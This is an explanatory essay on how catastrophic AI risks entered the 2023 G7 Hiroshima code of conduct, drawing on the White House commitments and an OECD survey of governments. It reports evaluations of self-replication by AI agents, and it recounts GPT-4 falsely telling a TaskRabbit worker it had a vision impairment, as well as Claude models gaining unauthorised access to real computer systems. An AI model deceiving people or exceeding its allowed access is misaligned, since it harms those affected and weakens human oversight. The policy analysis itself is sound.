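# Frontier and catastrophic risks in the G7 Hiroshima AI Process texts

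## The Hiroshima Process, its texts and the risks at issue

The G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process, or Hiroshima Process, in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, to develop rules for the most advanced AI systems. Its best-known products are two voluntary texts of 30 October 2023: eleven guiding principles for organizations that develop such systems, and a longer code of conduct that turns the principles into actions. The code lists risks for developers to consider when they test their models, including bias, disinformation, help with weapons of mass destruction, computer attacks and models that copy themselves. Support has since spread well beyond the G7. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), counted 66 countries and regions in the process's Friends Group by March 2026.

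The G7 (Group of Seven) consists of the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. The European Union also takes part as a member but is not counted among the seven. The presidency rotates each year, and the country holding it sets the agenda and hosts the summit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* explains that the group has no charter or secretariat, and the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025) states that it has no legal existence. The G7 therefore cannot legislate. Its texts record what the member governments were willing to agree on in public on a certain date, and a company that ignores them breaks no law.

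### From May to December 2023

- **19–21 May.** The leaders met in Hiroshima. In their communiqué, which Japan's Cabinet Office reproduces in *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023) ("G7 Hiroshima Summit"), they told ministers to set up the process through a working group and to hold discussions on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, by the end of the year.
- **July and August.** The OECD, an intergovernmental body that does policy research for mostly rich countries, compiled a report on the risks and opportunities that G7 governments saw in generative AI.
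- **7 September.** Digital ministers endorsed that report, published ten draft points and promised both guiding principles and a code, according to the G7 ministers' statement of September 2023.
- **October.** The European Commission ran a survey of interested parties to guide the process. CERRE (2023), a Brussels think tank, was among those that answered.
- **30 October.** The leaders welcomed the finished principles and code, and gave ministers until the end of the year to complete a wider policy framework. They added, in the G7 leaders' statement of October 2023, that they looked forward to the UK's AI Safety Summit.
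- **1–2 November.** The UK held that summit at Bletchley Park.
- **1 December.** Ministers met by video and adopted the framework, along with a work plan for Italy's presidency in 2024, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications records in *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023).
- **6 December.** The leaders endorsed the result in the G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders Statement* (2023).

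Accounts of the process sometimes conflate its last stages. For example, the background section of *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by CAIDP, a campaign group for democratic AI policy, dates the policy framework to 30 October. The leaders had only the two texts for developers on that day, and the framework came a month later.

### The documents and their legal status

Officially the December framework has four elements, but the principles exist in two versions, so there are five things to keep apart.

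The earliest text is the OECD's report, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), which gives the results of a questionnaire to G7 members. The OECD presented these as a snapshot of the first half of 2023. The report was an input to the talks and contains no rules.

The G7's two October texts are the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*. Both concern "advanced AI systems", by which the G7 meant the most advanced foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and generative AI systems. Neither text sets a threshold, in computing power or anything else, for what counts as most advanced. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) think the G7 probably left the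 definition loose so that the definition could keep up with the technology.

In December 2023 the G7 ministers extended the principles to everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI. This version, annexed to their statement, repeats the eleven headings without their explanatory text and adds a twelfth principle on responsible use. The new principle's only example of a risk is the spread of disinformation.

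The fifth product is a set of cooperation projects. The G7's full December 2023 text lists an international challenge on trust and disinformation, work on tracing and labelling AI-generated content, a US–EU arrangement on AI and a US–UK–Canada partnership on AI for development. None of these is described as work on weapons, cyberattacks or self-replication. Projects require money and staff, so they are a fair guide to what governments wanted to do together. By that measure, the G7's concern in December 2023 was fake content.

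The G7 called the code "voluntary guidance" in its opening lines. Some passages sound firmer, such as those saying that "organizations commit" to certain actions, but developers that have never endorsed the code have made no such commitment, and the G7 set no penalty for those that endorse it and then fall short. The G7 did promise to develop monitoring tools with the OECD, which later led to a public questionnaire for developers.

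Lawyers call such texts soft law. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that soft law can still matter. Companies may follow it because they expect regulation, parties may refer to it in contracts, and courts may consider it when deciding who is liable for a harm. A legislature can also copy it into a statute, so the exact wording of the code matters more than its voluntary status suggests.

### A common slip about the two October texts

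The Hiroshima code of conduct lists specific catastrophic risks under its first action. The guiding principles do not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber capability or self-replication, although people often write that the "principles" cover weapons and self-replicating AI.

The G7's principles and code are easy to confuse because the G7 published them on the same day, with nearly the same title and the same eleven headings. Under the first heading, both contain a nearly identical paragraph on testing. That section of the principles ends there, while the code adds instructions on when and where to test, followed by the list of seven kinds of risk.

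The guiding principles contain some similar language. The G7 wrote that organizations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or enable criminal misuse, and encouraged developers to share information about "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities". The word "cybersecurity" also appears, but in a passage about protecting a developer's own models from theft.

The terms "loss of control", "frontier" and "catastrophic" appear in neither text. Anyone who cites the Hiroshima texts as a G7 position on losing control of AI is reading that position into them, most likely based on the item on self-replication.

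The gap between the texts may not be very significant. The Government of Japan's account of the process says that the wording is somewhat abstract so that people with different perspectives could agree on it, and that the code is more detailed and includes examples of risks. Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired Japan's AI Strategy Council, called it "a great achievement" to have included that much specificity. If the principles were general by design, the fact that they don't mention weapons does not show that any government objected to the subject.

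### How the risks differ from bias and disinformation

Most earlier AI policy dealt with the risks of bias and disinformation. A biased model has usually picked up a pattern from its training data, which it repeats in thousands of ordinary decisions without anyone intending it. Disinformation is intended to harm, and AI models make it easier to produce false text and images. In *Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence*, The Living Library quotes an OECD abstract that lists discrimination, distorted public debate and markets, and incitement to violence as possible results. Such harm can be grave, but it mostly builds up from many separate cases, so it can be counted. The OECD keeps a running record of AI incidents, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which used the entries up to August 2026, found harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets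 among them. However, incident counts are a poor guide to rare disasters, because they can't include catastrophes that have not yet happened.

In CBRN misuse, a person who already wants a weapon uses a model for expertise. The model can explain a step, correct a mistake or suggest a design, so that someone with less training gets further, but the person still needs materials and a place to work. Governments worry about this even if attempts are rare, because one success could kill a great many people. The evidence comes mainly from tests of models and expert judgment. Bengio and 68 colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, report that three leading developers put extra safeguards on new models because their own testing could not rule out help with biological weapons, which is a weaker finding than showing that the models could help. According to Inside Privacy's *International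 AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the following year's edition found that the real-world risk remained substantially uncertain because of the practical barriers to making such weapons. Other experts are more alarmed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites an international group of scientists who warned in April 2026 that AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. Nearly all of this evidence concerns biology and, to a lesser degree, chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a section on biological and chemical risks but none on radiological or nuclear ones.

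Offensive cyber capability means skill at finding flaws in software and using them to break in. An attacker needs no laboratory and can try the same method on many targets at once. The damage ranges from petty theft to the failure of a power grid or a hospital network. Defenders need the same skill to find and repair the flaws, so a developer cannot simply remove it from a model. The evidence for this risk includes real attacks. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international safety report, cited the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in cyberattacks in late 2025, allegedly by a Chinese state-sponsored group (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*).

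Self-replication is when a model makes working copies of itself without being told to by the people responsible for it. To do so, it would need access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to computers that can run them. This does not require a malicious user. A copy is not harmful in itself, but once one exists, switching off a single machine would no longer stop the system, so any other fault becomes harder to undo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives self-replication no section of its own, perhaps because it matters chiefly as a step towards more serious harm.

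Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. It overlaps with self-replication, but either can occur without the other. A model might copy itself in a sealed test while its developers watch, and people might lose control of a system that never copied itself.

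According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 safety report classes loss of control as a malfunction, and cyberattacks and biological weapons as malicious use. Estimates of the scale of loss of control vary enormously. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees, based on twelve scenarios from the literature: deviation, "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control. Its severity scale is arbitrary and uses economic impact as a proxy, so it is better for ranking the scenarios than for measuring them. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects the problem to emerge gradually, and complains that people in AI policy often treat it as close to science fiction.

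The officials who negotiated the code in 2023 had none of these later findings. They listed weapons and self-replication more because of what they expected of future models than because of recorded harm.

### Driver or late arrival

Did concern about frontier AI drive the Hiroshima Process, or did governments begin the process for other reasons and take up that concern later? "Frontier AI" was the term used at Bletchley Park for the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

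In May 2023 the G7 leaders suggested that the talks could cover governance, intellectual property, transparency, foreign information manipulation including disinformation, and responsible use. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, summed up the issues as "from copyright to disinformation". The list does not mention weapons or runaway systems, but the word "could" left room for other topics, and an agenda shows only what governments were willing to endorse. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *G7 summit calls for international AI standards* quotes an official at the summit on "incredibly far-reaching implications", which could describe the listed issues alone or these other risks as well.

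If a risk is absent in September and present in October, we can tell from the drafts when it was added, but not from the drafts alone why. Where a passage in the code closely matches an earlier text, such as the commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in July 2023, the drafters probably worked from that text. They may have copied it because they agreed with it or because it was convenient.

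Participants can explain the motives, but they usually do so afterwards, when they have an achievement to promote. With that caveat, the Government of Japan traces the process to the rapid spread of generative AI and does not mention weapons. What developers report and what the G7 repeats in later years are evidence of how much the list came to matter, but only weak evidence of how it got into the texts.

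Timing is the easiest evidence to read too much into. The leaders published the two texts two days before the Bletchley summit and two months before the deadline they had set in May. The summit may well have led them to publish sooner, but the content could have been the same without it.

The two accounts differ on when weapons and self-replication should appear in the texts. If frontier safety drove the process, they should appear early, in the mandate and in what governments told the OECD that summer. If it was added late, they should appear suddenly, in one place, and in wording that someone else had already used. The May mandate fits the second account better.

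## The White House commitments of July 2023

The closest American forerunner of the code's risk list is a set of eight voluntary commitments on AI that the Biden administration announced on 21 July 2023, two months after the Hiroshima summit. Seven companies accepted them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a commentary by researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS, Tim Fist observed that the seven included most of the developers able to build a model as capable as the best at the time.

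In September the White House announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all sixteen companies on their promises.

Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, each company promised to:

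1. test its models for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, using both its own staff and outsiders;
2. share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights from outside attackers and from its own staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks;
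6. publish reports on what its models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build frontier AI systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The catastrophic risks come in under the first commitment, which is about red-teaming: testing a system by deliberately trying to make it do harm or fail. In designing these tests, the companies agreed to "give significant attention" to five areas:

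- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as the ways a model could make it easier to develop, design, acquire or use a weapon;
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting software flaws;
- the effects of connecting models to other systems and tools, including the capacity to control physical systems;
- self-replication, or whether models can "make copies of themselves";
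- societal risks, among them biased or discriminatory output.

The commitment does not list nuclear weapons, though Wang and colleagues include them in their summary of it. The White House qualified the cyber item by adding that such capabilities also have defensive uses and might be appropriate to include in a system.

Self-replication and tool use appear only in this detailed list. The preface and the public announcement mention only biological, cyber and societal risks. Anyone who later copied self-replication from the commitments into another document must therefore have worked from the full text.

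### Which models the promises covered

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, but didn't explain how to measure overall power. The promise to test therefore covered no model that was publicly available on the day of the announcement. As Fist pointed out, it also wouldn't cover a new model that equalled GPT-4, and it apparently wouldn't cover specialised systems, such as those for designing molecules.

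The July wording would have made little sense for most of the September group. Salesforce or Adobe could have signed it and never had to test a model, as long as their models did not overtake OpenAI's. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models more powerful than the signing company's own best existing model. Companies also need to consider the five areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so a maker of image software could reasonably skip the test for self-replication.

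### Where the five areas came from

Four months before the announcement, OpenAI had published results in all five areas. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to test early versions of the model.

To assess weapons risks, the testers put a set of questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI thought this would most help people without scientific training. But the answers were often too vague to use, long ones contained more errors, and the testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The tests included nuclear weapons, so it is a little odd that the White House list omits them.

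GPT-4's cyber results were weaker. It could explain some flaws in short pieces of code and draft convincing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords), but it was poor at writing code to exploit the flaws it found. OpenAI also found that both the early model and the released one still reinforced stereotypes.

To test GPT-4's use of tools in chemistry, a tester connected it to a literature search, a molecule database, a synthesis planner and a tool that checked whether a compound was for sale. Given a leukaemia drug, the system found similar compounds that the tester could buy. The drug served as a harmless example, but OpenAI warned that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous chemicals.

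OpenAI relied on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, to test GPT-4 for self-replication. ARC placed the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then examined whether such a program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. The versions ARC tried were ineffective at this, but ARC had no access to the final version and could not train the model further for the task.

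In a famous episode from these tests, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle used to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that ARC's fuller account shows heavy human help behind the exchange, so the story is less alarming than it sounds.

In December 2023 the team gave a more careful account in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which set four abilities as the standard for autonomous replication. A system must make money, use it to obtain computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and change its approach when a plan fails. The team tested four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on Claude, on twelve tasks that it considered easier than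 replication. The agents completed only the easiest. In one attempt to steal the password of a student who had agreed to take part, the agent researched a different person with the same name. The team concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate on their own, but that the tests could not rule out the ability in the next generation.

The White House used a much looser phrase, "make copies", which would cover a model that copied its weights onto a second server, whether or not it could pay for the server or keep running there.

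Anthropic had meanwhile concentrated on biology. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which Anthropic published five days after the announcement, describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over the previous six months, on a model without the safeguards of the public version. The model sometimes gave accurate, expert-level information. Anthropic judged that the model's advantage over using the internet alone was probably small but growing, and that the danger could become real within two to three years. It also found that changing the training and filtering the model's output reduced the risk. Anthropic withheld the details because it considered them too sensitive, so outsiders could not check most of these findings.

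Researchers had been asking for this kind of test to become routine. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023) proposed that developers check for nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation". It defined extreme risks as damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Several of its authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or ARC. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) applied the term "frontier AI" to foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its examples were weapons design, personalised disinformation, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control.

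The White House took up only part of this agenda. Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing both what a model can do and what it tends to do, such as seeking power, resisting being switched off or colluding with other AI systems. The five areas concern abilities and side effects, and none covers a tendency to escape control. A government that borrowed the list would have left out the same topic, so the absence of "loss of control" from a later text does not necessarily mean that anyone deleted it.

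The list overlaps closely with OpenAI's report, which suggests that it came from the laboratories. The overlap extends to tool use, which is not an obvious thing to put beside bioweapons and bias. Anthropic also wrote that it was pleased to "advocate for and join" the commitments, and that it had been sharing its findings with government. None of this is a White House statement about its sources, and officials had worries of their own. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reports that Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, discussed AI-related cyber risks with technology executives in April. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, mentions a bill by two senators to examine whether AI could help create new pathogens. Most plausibly, officials were already worried about biology and computer attacks, and the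 rest of the list, particularly self-replication, came from the companies' testing practice.

Such tests give more worrying results today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes UK government tests in which two models from 2024 and 2025 performed well at obtaining computing power but had mixed results on other steps towards replication. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which newer Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

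### Objections and replies

Most critics in July 2023 started with enforcement. In *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), the American privacy group EPIC complained that the White House had given no method for holding the companies accountable, and called for binding rules. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) noted that nobody had named the auditors. The administration largely agreed, calling the commitments "only a first step" in its own text and saying that managing the risks would take new laws. In an NPR interview that appears in WFDD's *White House and big tech companies release commitments managing AI*, White House chief of staff Jeff Zients promised to use "every lever" to enforce the commitments, but also said that legislation was necessary.

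The later record mostly supports the critics. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. A company might keep its security measures secret for good reason, so these figures understate what companies did. But this also supports the critics' point that the White House had created no way for the public to find out. The United States has continued to use voluntary arrangements. Leading developers agreed in August 2026 to an unpublished framework for government review of frontier models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

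Others objected to the companies' role in the talks. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that technology leaders should join the conversation but not lead it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, feared that established firms would shape the rules to suit themselves. The White House pointed to its meetings with civil rights and union leaders and said that other companies were welcome to join. Eight did so within two months, though the text was already finished by then.

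Consumer Watchdog's *The White House AI Guidelines* called the agreement closer to public relations than to meaningful action, since the companies were already doing much of what they promised. According to FedScoop, an official told reporters that some commitments would change the companies' existing practice. Consumer Watchdog's criticism is fair at least for red-teaming at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both had run such tests before they promised to. Their earlier testing probably made the promise easy to obtain.

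The evidence for the risks in the five areas was uneven. Self-replication could most fairly be called speculative, since ARC had looked for the ability and failed to find it. Testers had measured a modest effect in biology, and OpenAI had found bias in the model it released. Anderljung and colleagues gave the main argument for testing even the speculative risks. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly as models improve, so a developer that waits for evidence of harm will test too late. That is a good reason to run a test, but it gives little indication of how likely the harm is.

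Some specialists thought the commitments were too weak on these risks. Ee and O'Brien observed that the commitments did not tie the decision to release a model to its test results. A company could find that its model helped with bioweapons, release it anyway and still have kept its promise to test. Paul Scharre of CNAS saw "a gaping hole" in the passage on model weights, because the companies could still publish them. Meta had released its Llama 2 model that week, and a version without safeguards appeared online within a day.

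### The plan for an international code

The White House intended the commitments to spread to other countries, and the preface to the July text promises work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct" for AI. American and EU officials had already said in May, after talks in Sweden, that they would draft a voluntary code within weeks and open it to "all like-minded countries", the broadcaster NDTV reported.

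A few days after the July announcement, Secretary of State Blinken and Secretary of Commerce Raimondo wrote in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that the United States would work through the G7's Hiroshima Process in the coming weeks "to expand and internationalise these commitments". They hoped the G7's work could inform a code for companies and governments, along with common regulatory principles for states.

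This is the clearest evidence that the American list was on its way to the G7 by late July and that the United States wanted it there, but it is weaker evidence that catastrophic risk was the reason. Blinken and Raimondo mentioned bioweapons and cyberattacks after false information, bias and repression, and did not mention self-replication. They described the commitments as a way "to limit near-term risks". They raised longer-term risks separately, as a subject for work with other governments, just before mentioning the UK's planned summit.

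The White House listed twenty countries that it had consulted while developing the commitments, including the other six G7 members (Japan, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and the UK). It did not say what it had shown them or whether any of them had commented on the five areas.

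## The OECD survey of G7 governments, summer 2023

By late July 2023, when Blinken and Raimondo wrote of taking the American commitments to the G7, the Hiroshima Process already had an agenda. The G7's digital ministers had written most of it in April. Their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), adopted at Takasaki three weeks before the leaders met, set out plans for talks on generative AI that could cover governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. The leaders adopted these five topics almost unchanged on 20 May. Where the ministers had written of disinformation, including foreign information manipulation, the leaders put foreign manipulation first.

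The ministers had also mentioned a need to "continue promoting safety and trust" as the technology developed, but the leaders left this out of their instructions for the process. The ministers described the misuse they opposed as using AI to undermine democratic values, suppress free expression and threaten human rights, so the phrase probably did not refer to weapons or runaway systems.

The leaders' instructions didn't connect weapons of mass destruction with the idea that future AI models might be more dangerous, though both subjects were being discussed around that weekend. In the preamble to the communiqué, the G7 (2023) listed disarmament and non-proliferation second among its commitments, straight after support for Ukraine. RTÉ's *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI* noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told US senators a few days earlier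 that regulation would be critical as models became more powerful.

### How the survey worked

Japan ran the survey, though people usually call it the OECD's. The fullest account of the method comes from 上河辺 (2023), a researcher at JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation concerned with the use of data, in *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* ("International Rule-Making on AI and the Impact of Generative AI"). According to this account, Japan set up the G7 working group on 30 May. Its members, the national officials who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting, met on 31 May and 5 July. In June, Japan sent a questionnaire to the G7 members and asked the OECD to analyse the replies.

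The first chapter of the OECD's report uses the organisation's own data to describe the growth of generative AI, and the second analyses the questionnaire. As the phrase *Towards a G7 Common Understanding on Generative AI* in the report's full title suggests, the OECD wanted the answers to help the G7 agree on common policy priorities.

The survey's timing bears on whether the United States influenced the answers. Japan sent the questionnaire weeks before the White House published its commitments on 21 July, and the OECD describes the results as trends from the first half of the year, so most governments probably answered before they could read the published commitments. However, the White House had consulted all of them at some point while preparing the commitments.

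A government that answered the questionnaire in June also faced immediate privacy and copyright problems, but no comparable case involving a weapon. 上河辺 records that Japan's privacy regulator cautioned OpenAI on 2 June about collecting sensitive personal information. A week later the Japanese government adopted an intellectual property plan that dealt with generative AI and copyright. On 21 June the G7's data protection authorities issued a joint statement telling developers to obey existing privacy law.

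### What the governments answered

Every respondent named disinformation and the opinion manipulation that comes with it as a risk of generative AI. Most named intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy. 上河辺 reports these results in words, without counts.

Canada's Privacy Commissioner told Canadian parliamentarians the order of the risks that autumn. In a statement of 25 October on openparliament.ca (2023), a site that republishes parliamentary debates, he said that disinformation had worried the G7 ministers most and that privacy came third. In another statement on the site, he mentioned disinformation, copyright, privacy, and exaggerated bias and discrimination, in that order. He was arguing for stronger privacy protection, so he had a reason to bring up the survey, but he is unlikely to have invented a ranking that put his own subject third. His order also fits the Japanese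 account.

The survey had at most eight respondents, counting the EU, so "all" means seven or eight governments and "most" could mean as few as four. A different answer from one government might have swapped copyright and privacy in the ranking. The agreement on disinformation is much firmer than the order of the risks below it.

The ministers' statement of 7 September lists the benefits as productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis. The ministers did not say whether this was the governments' order of preference. They singled out one of the joint G7 projects that members had identified in the OECD report, research on techniques for recognising AI-generated disinformation. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative whose secretariat is at the OECD, was already working on something similar. In July it proposed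 that developers should have to demonstrate, before releasing a foundation model, a reliable way of detecting its output.

### From the survey to the ministers' summary

The ministers met by video for an hour on 7 September. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023) lists all seven countries, the EU, the OECD and GPAI as taking part. An hour is enough time to approve a statement that officials have prepared, but not to negotiate one, so the working group most likely wrote the summary of the risks.

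According to that summary, the OECD report's key areas of concern were "transparency, disinformation, intellectual property rights", privacy and personal data, fairness, security and safety, "amongst others". The list isn't a ranking. Transparency comes first, although neither the Japanese account nor the Privacy Commissioner mentions it among the leading risks, and it is more a remedy than a risk. But it was one of the five topics the leaders set in May, and Takeaki Matsumoto, the Japanese communications minister who chaired the meeting, used it as his example of a priority when he reported to Japan's AI Strategy Council the next day, according to minutes published by the Cabinet Office.

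The AI Strategy Council drew up its own list of AI risks on 26 May, days before Japan sent out the questionnaire. A presentation by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists seven: leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data, easier and more sophisticated crime, disinformation that destabilises society, more sophisticated cyberattacks, the use of generative AI in schools, copyright infringement, and unemployment. The list is useful because the council was advising the Japanese government and did not have to keep to the G7's five topics.

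| Concern | G7 leaders, 20 May | Japan's council, 26 May | Survey answers, as 上河辺 and the Privacy Commissioner describe them | G7 ministers, 7 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | yes | yes | all respondents | yes |
| Intellectual property | yes | yes | most | yes |
| Privacy | no | yes | most | yes |
| Bias or fairness | no | no | yes, after privacy | yes |
| Transparency | yes | no | not mentioned | yes |
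| Cyberattacks or security | no | yes | not mentioned | yes, as "security" |
| Safety | no | no | not mentioned | yes |
| Weapons, self-replication or loss of control | no | no | not mentioned | no |

The last row needs some care because both descriptions of the answers concentrate on the most common ones. A short summary could easily have left out weapons if one or two governments named them, or cyberattacks if a larger number did. The Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023) ("Overview of the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Ministerial Meeting") likewise presents the ministers' risks as examples. The summaries do show that no catastrophic risk had enough support, or seemed important enough, for anyone to mention it when explaining the results.

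### What "security and safety" meant

The only words in the ministers' summary that could cover catastrophic risks are the last two, "security" and "safety". The ministers defined neither.

"Security" most likely meant the protection of computers and data. The same ministers had mostly used the word for networks, undersea cables, software and data in the Takasaki declaration. At the council meeting on 8 September, Japan's minister for cybersecurity talked about preventing leaks of confidential information when officials used generative AI. But Japan's own list included attacks made more sophisticated by AI, which is closer to the offensive cyber capability that the White House had asked companies to test for. So a Japanese official who read "security" in the statement might have thought of protecting computers and data or of AI-assisted attacks, but probably not of biological weapons.

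"Safety" is harder to interpret, since it can mean anything from a chatbot giving bad medical advice to the loss of control of a powerful system. In the same statement, the ministers promised "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, using the same three adjectives in the same order as the title of the White House's July commitments. At Takasaki, they had called the goal only "trustworthy AI". The two extra adjectives may have come from Washington, along with the wording of several of the ten draft principles that the ministers published that day. If so, "security and safety" in the risk summary could partly reflect American drafting rather than governments' questionnaire answers from June. This is speculative, since "safe" and "secure" are common words in AI policy and the ministers attributed the concerns to the OECD report.

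### How much weight the survey can bear

Japan asked all the G7 members, so the results have no sampling error despite the small number of respondents. Each government counted once, although the United States had far more influence over the leading developers than Canada or Italy did, since all seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July were American. The count is therefore a good measure of how widely the members shared a concern, but a poor guide to which member would write the first draft.

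The choice of respondents probably had some effect too. The working group consisted of digital policy officials, who routinely dealt with privacy, copyright and online disinformation. They were free to consult colleagues in defence or intelligence, but they had less reason than those colleagues to put weapons first.

The questions may also have led governments to their answers. The ministers described the OECD report as a stocktaking "based on priorities highlighted in" the leaders' communiqué. The communiqué had taken its topics from the Takasaki declaration, and the working group's members had helped to prepare the Takasaki meeting. To some extent, then, officials were answering questions about an agenda they had drafted themselves. But this can't explain the whole result, because governments also named privacy and bias, which were not among the five topics of May. A government that wanted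 to raise biological weapons could presumably have done so too.

The leaders had also asked about generative AI, which leads people to think of text and images, and therefore of fakes and copyright. The OECD's later paper on the future of AI, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), has a rather different list. It discusses ten priority risks, including increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks, manipulation and fraud, concentration of power and incidents in critical systems. Its abstract mentions cyberattacks first. The comparison is imperfect, because the paper came more than a year later and was not a poll of G7 governments, but it suggests that the OECD could arrive at graver risks by asking a different question.

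Still, the term "generative AI" did not rule out catastrophic risks. Three months before Japan wrote to the other governments, OpenAI had published a report on GPT-4, a generative model, that covered weapons and self-replication. The governments could have had such risks in mind when they answered, but the summaries suggest that most did not.

### Did ordinary harms set the agenda?

The argument that they did is that digital ministers in April, leaders in May, Japan's advisers a few days later, the governments in June and the ministers again in September all wrote about much the same harms. The membership of these groups overlapped, so their lists are not independent evidence, but none of the five added weapons or runaway systems. The one joint project that the ministers singled out from the OECD report was about disinformation. In December the G7 ministers made that report the first element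 of their finished policy framework, so they evidently did not regard its priorities as out of date.

Malgieri and Kamath (2023), in *Generative AI*, a report for the think tank CERRE, describe a perceived split between two views. They associate concern about "existential risk" mainly with people in the technology industry, and concern about democracy and human rights with scholars and activists. They blame sensationalist media for widening the split. Judging by the survey, the concerns of the G7's digital officials were much closer to those of the scholars and activists.

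Nearly all of this is compatible with the view that frontier safety shaped the Hiroshima texts, because the questionnaire covered governments' priorities, not the drafting of the texts. A government may think disinformation more urgent than bioweapons and still be happy for developers to test for both, so a paragraph on weapons needed only one determined sponsor and no strong objection. Malgieri and Kamath write that the October texts were based on EU and US drafts, and by then the US government had a list that included weapons and self-replication.

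The September statement gives this reply some support. The leaders had asked for discussions on generative AI, while the ministers wrote more broadly of "advanced AI systems". The ministers considered a code of conduct for developers especially urgent because the technology was improving so fast. Copyright and privacy disputes were already under way and did not depend on better models, so this worry about pace makes more sense if the ministers were also thinking about what the next models might do. However, better models would also make more convincing fakes.

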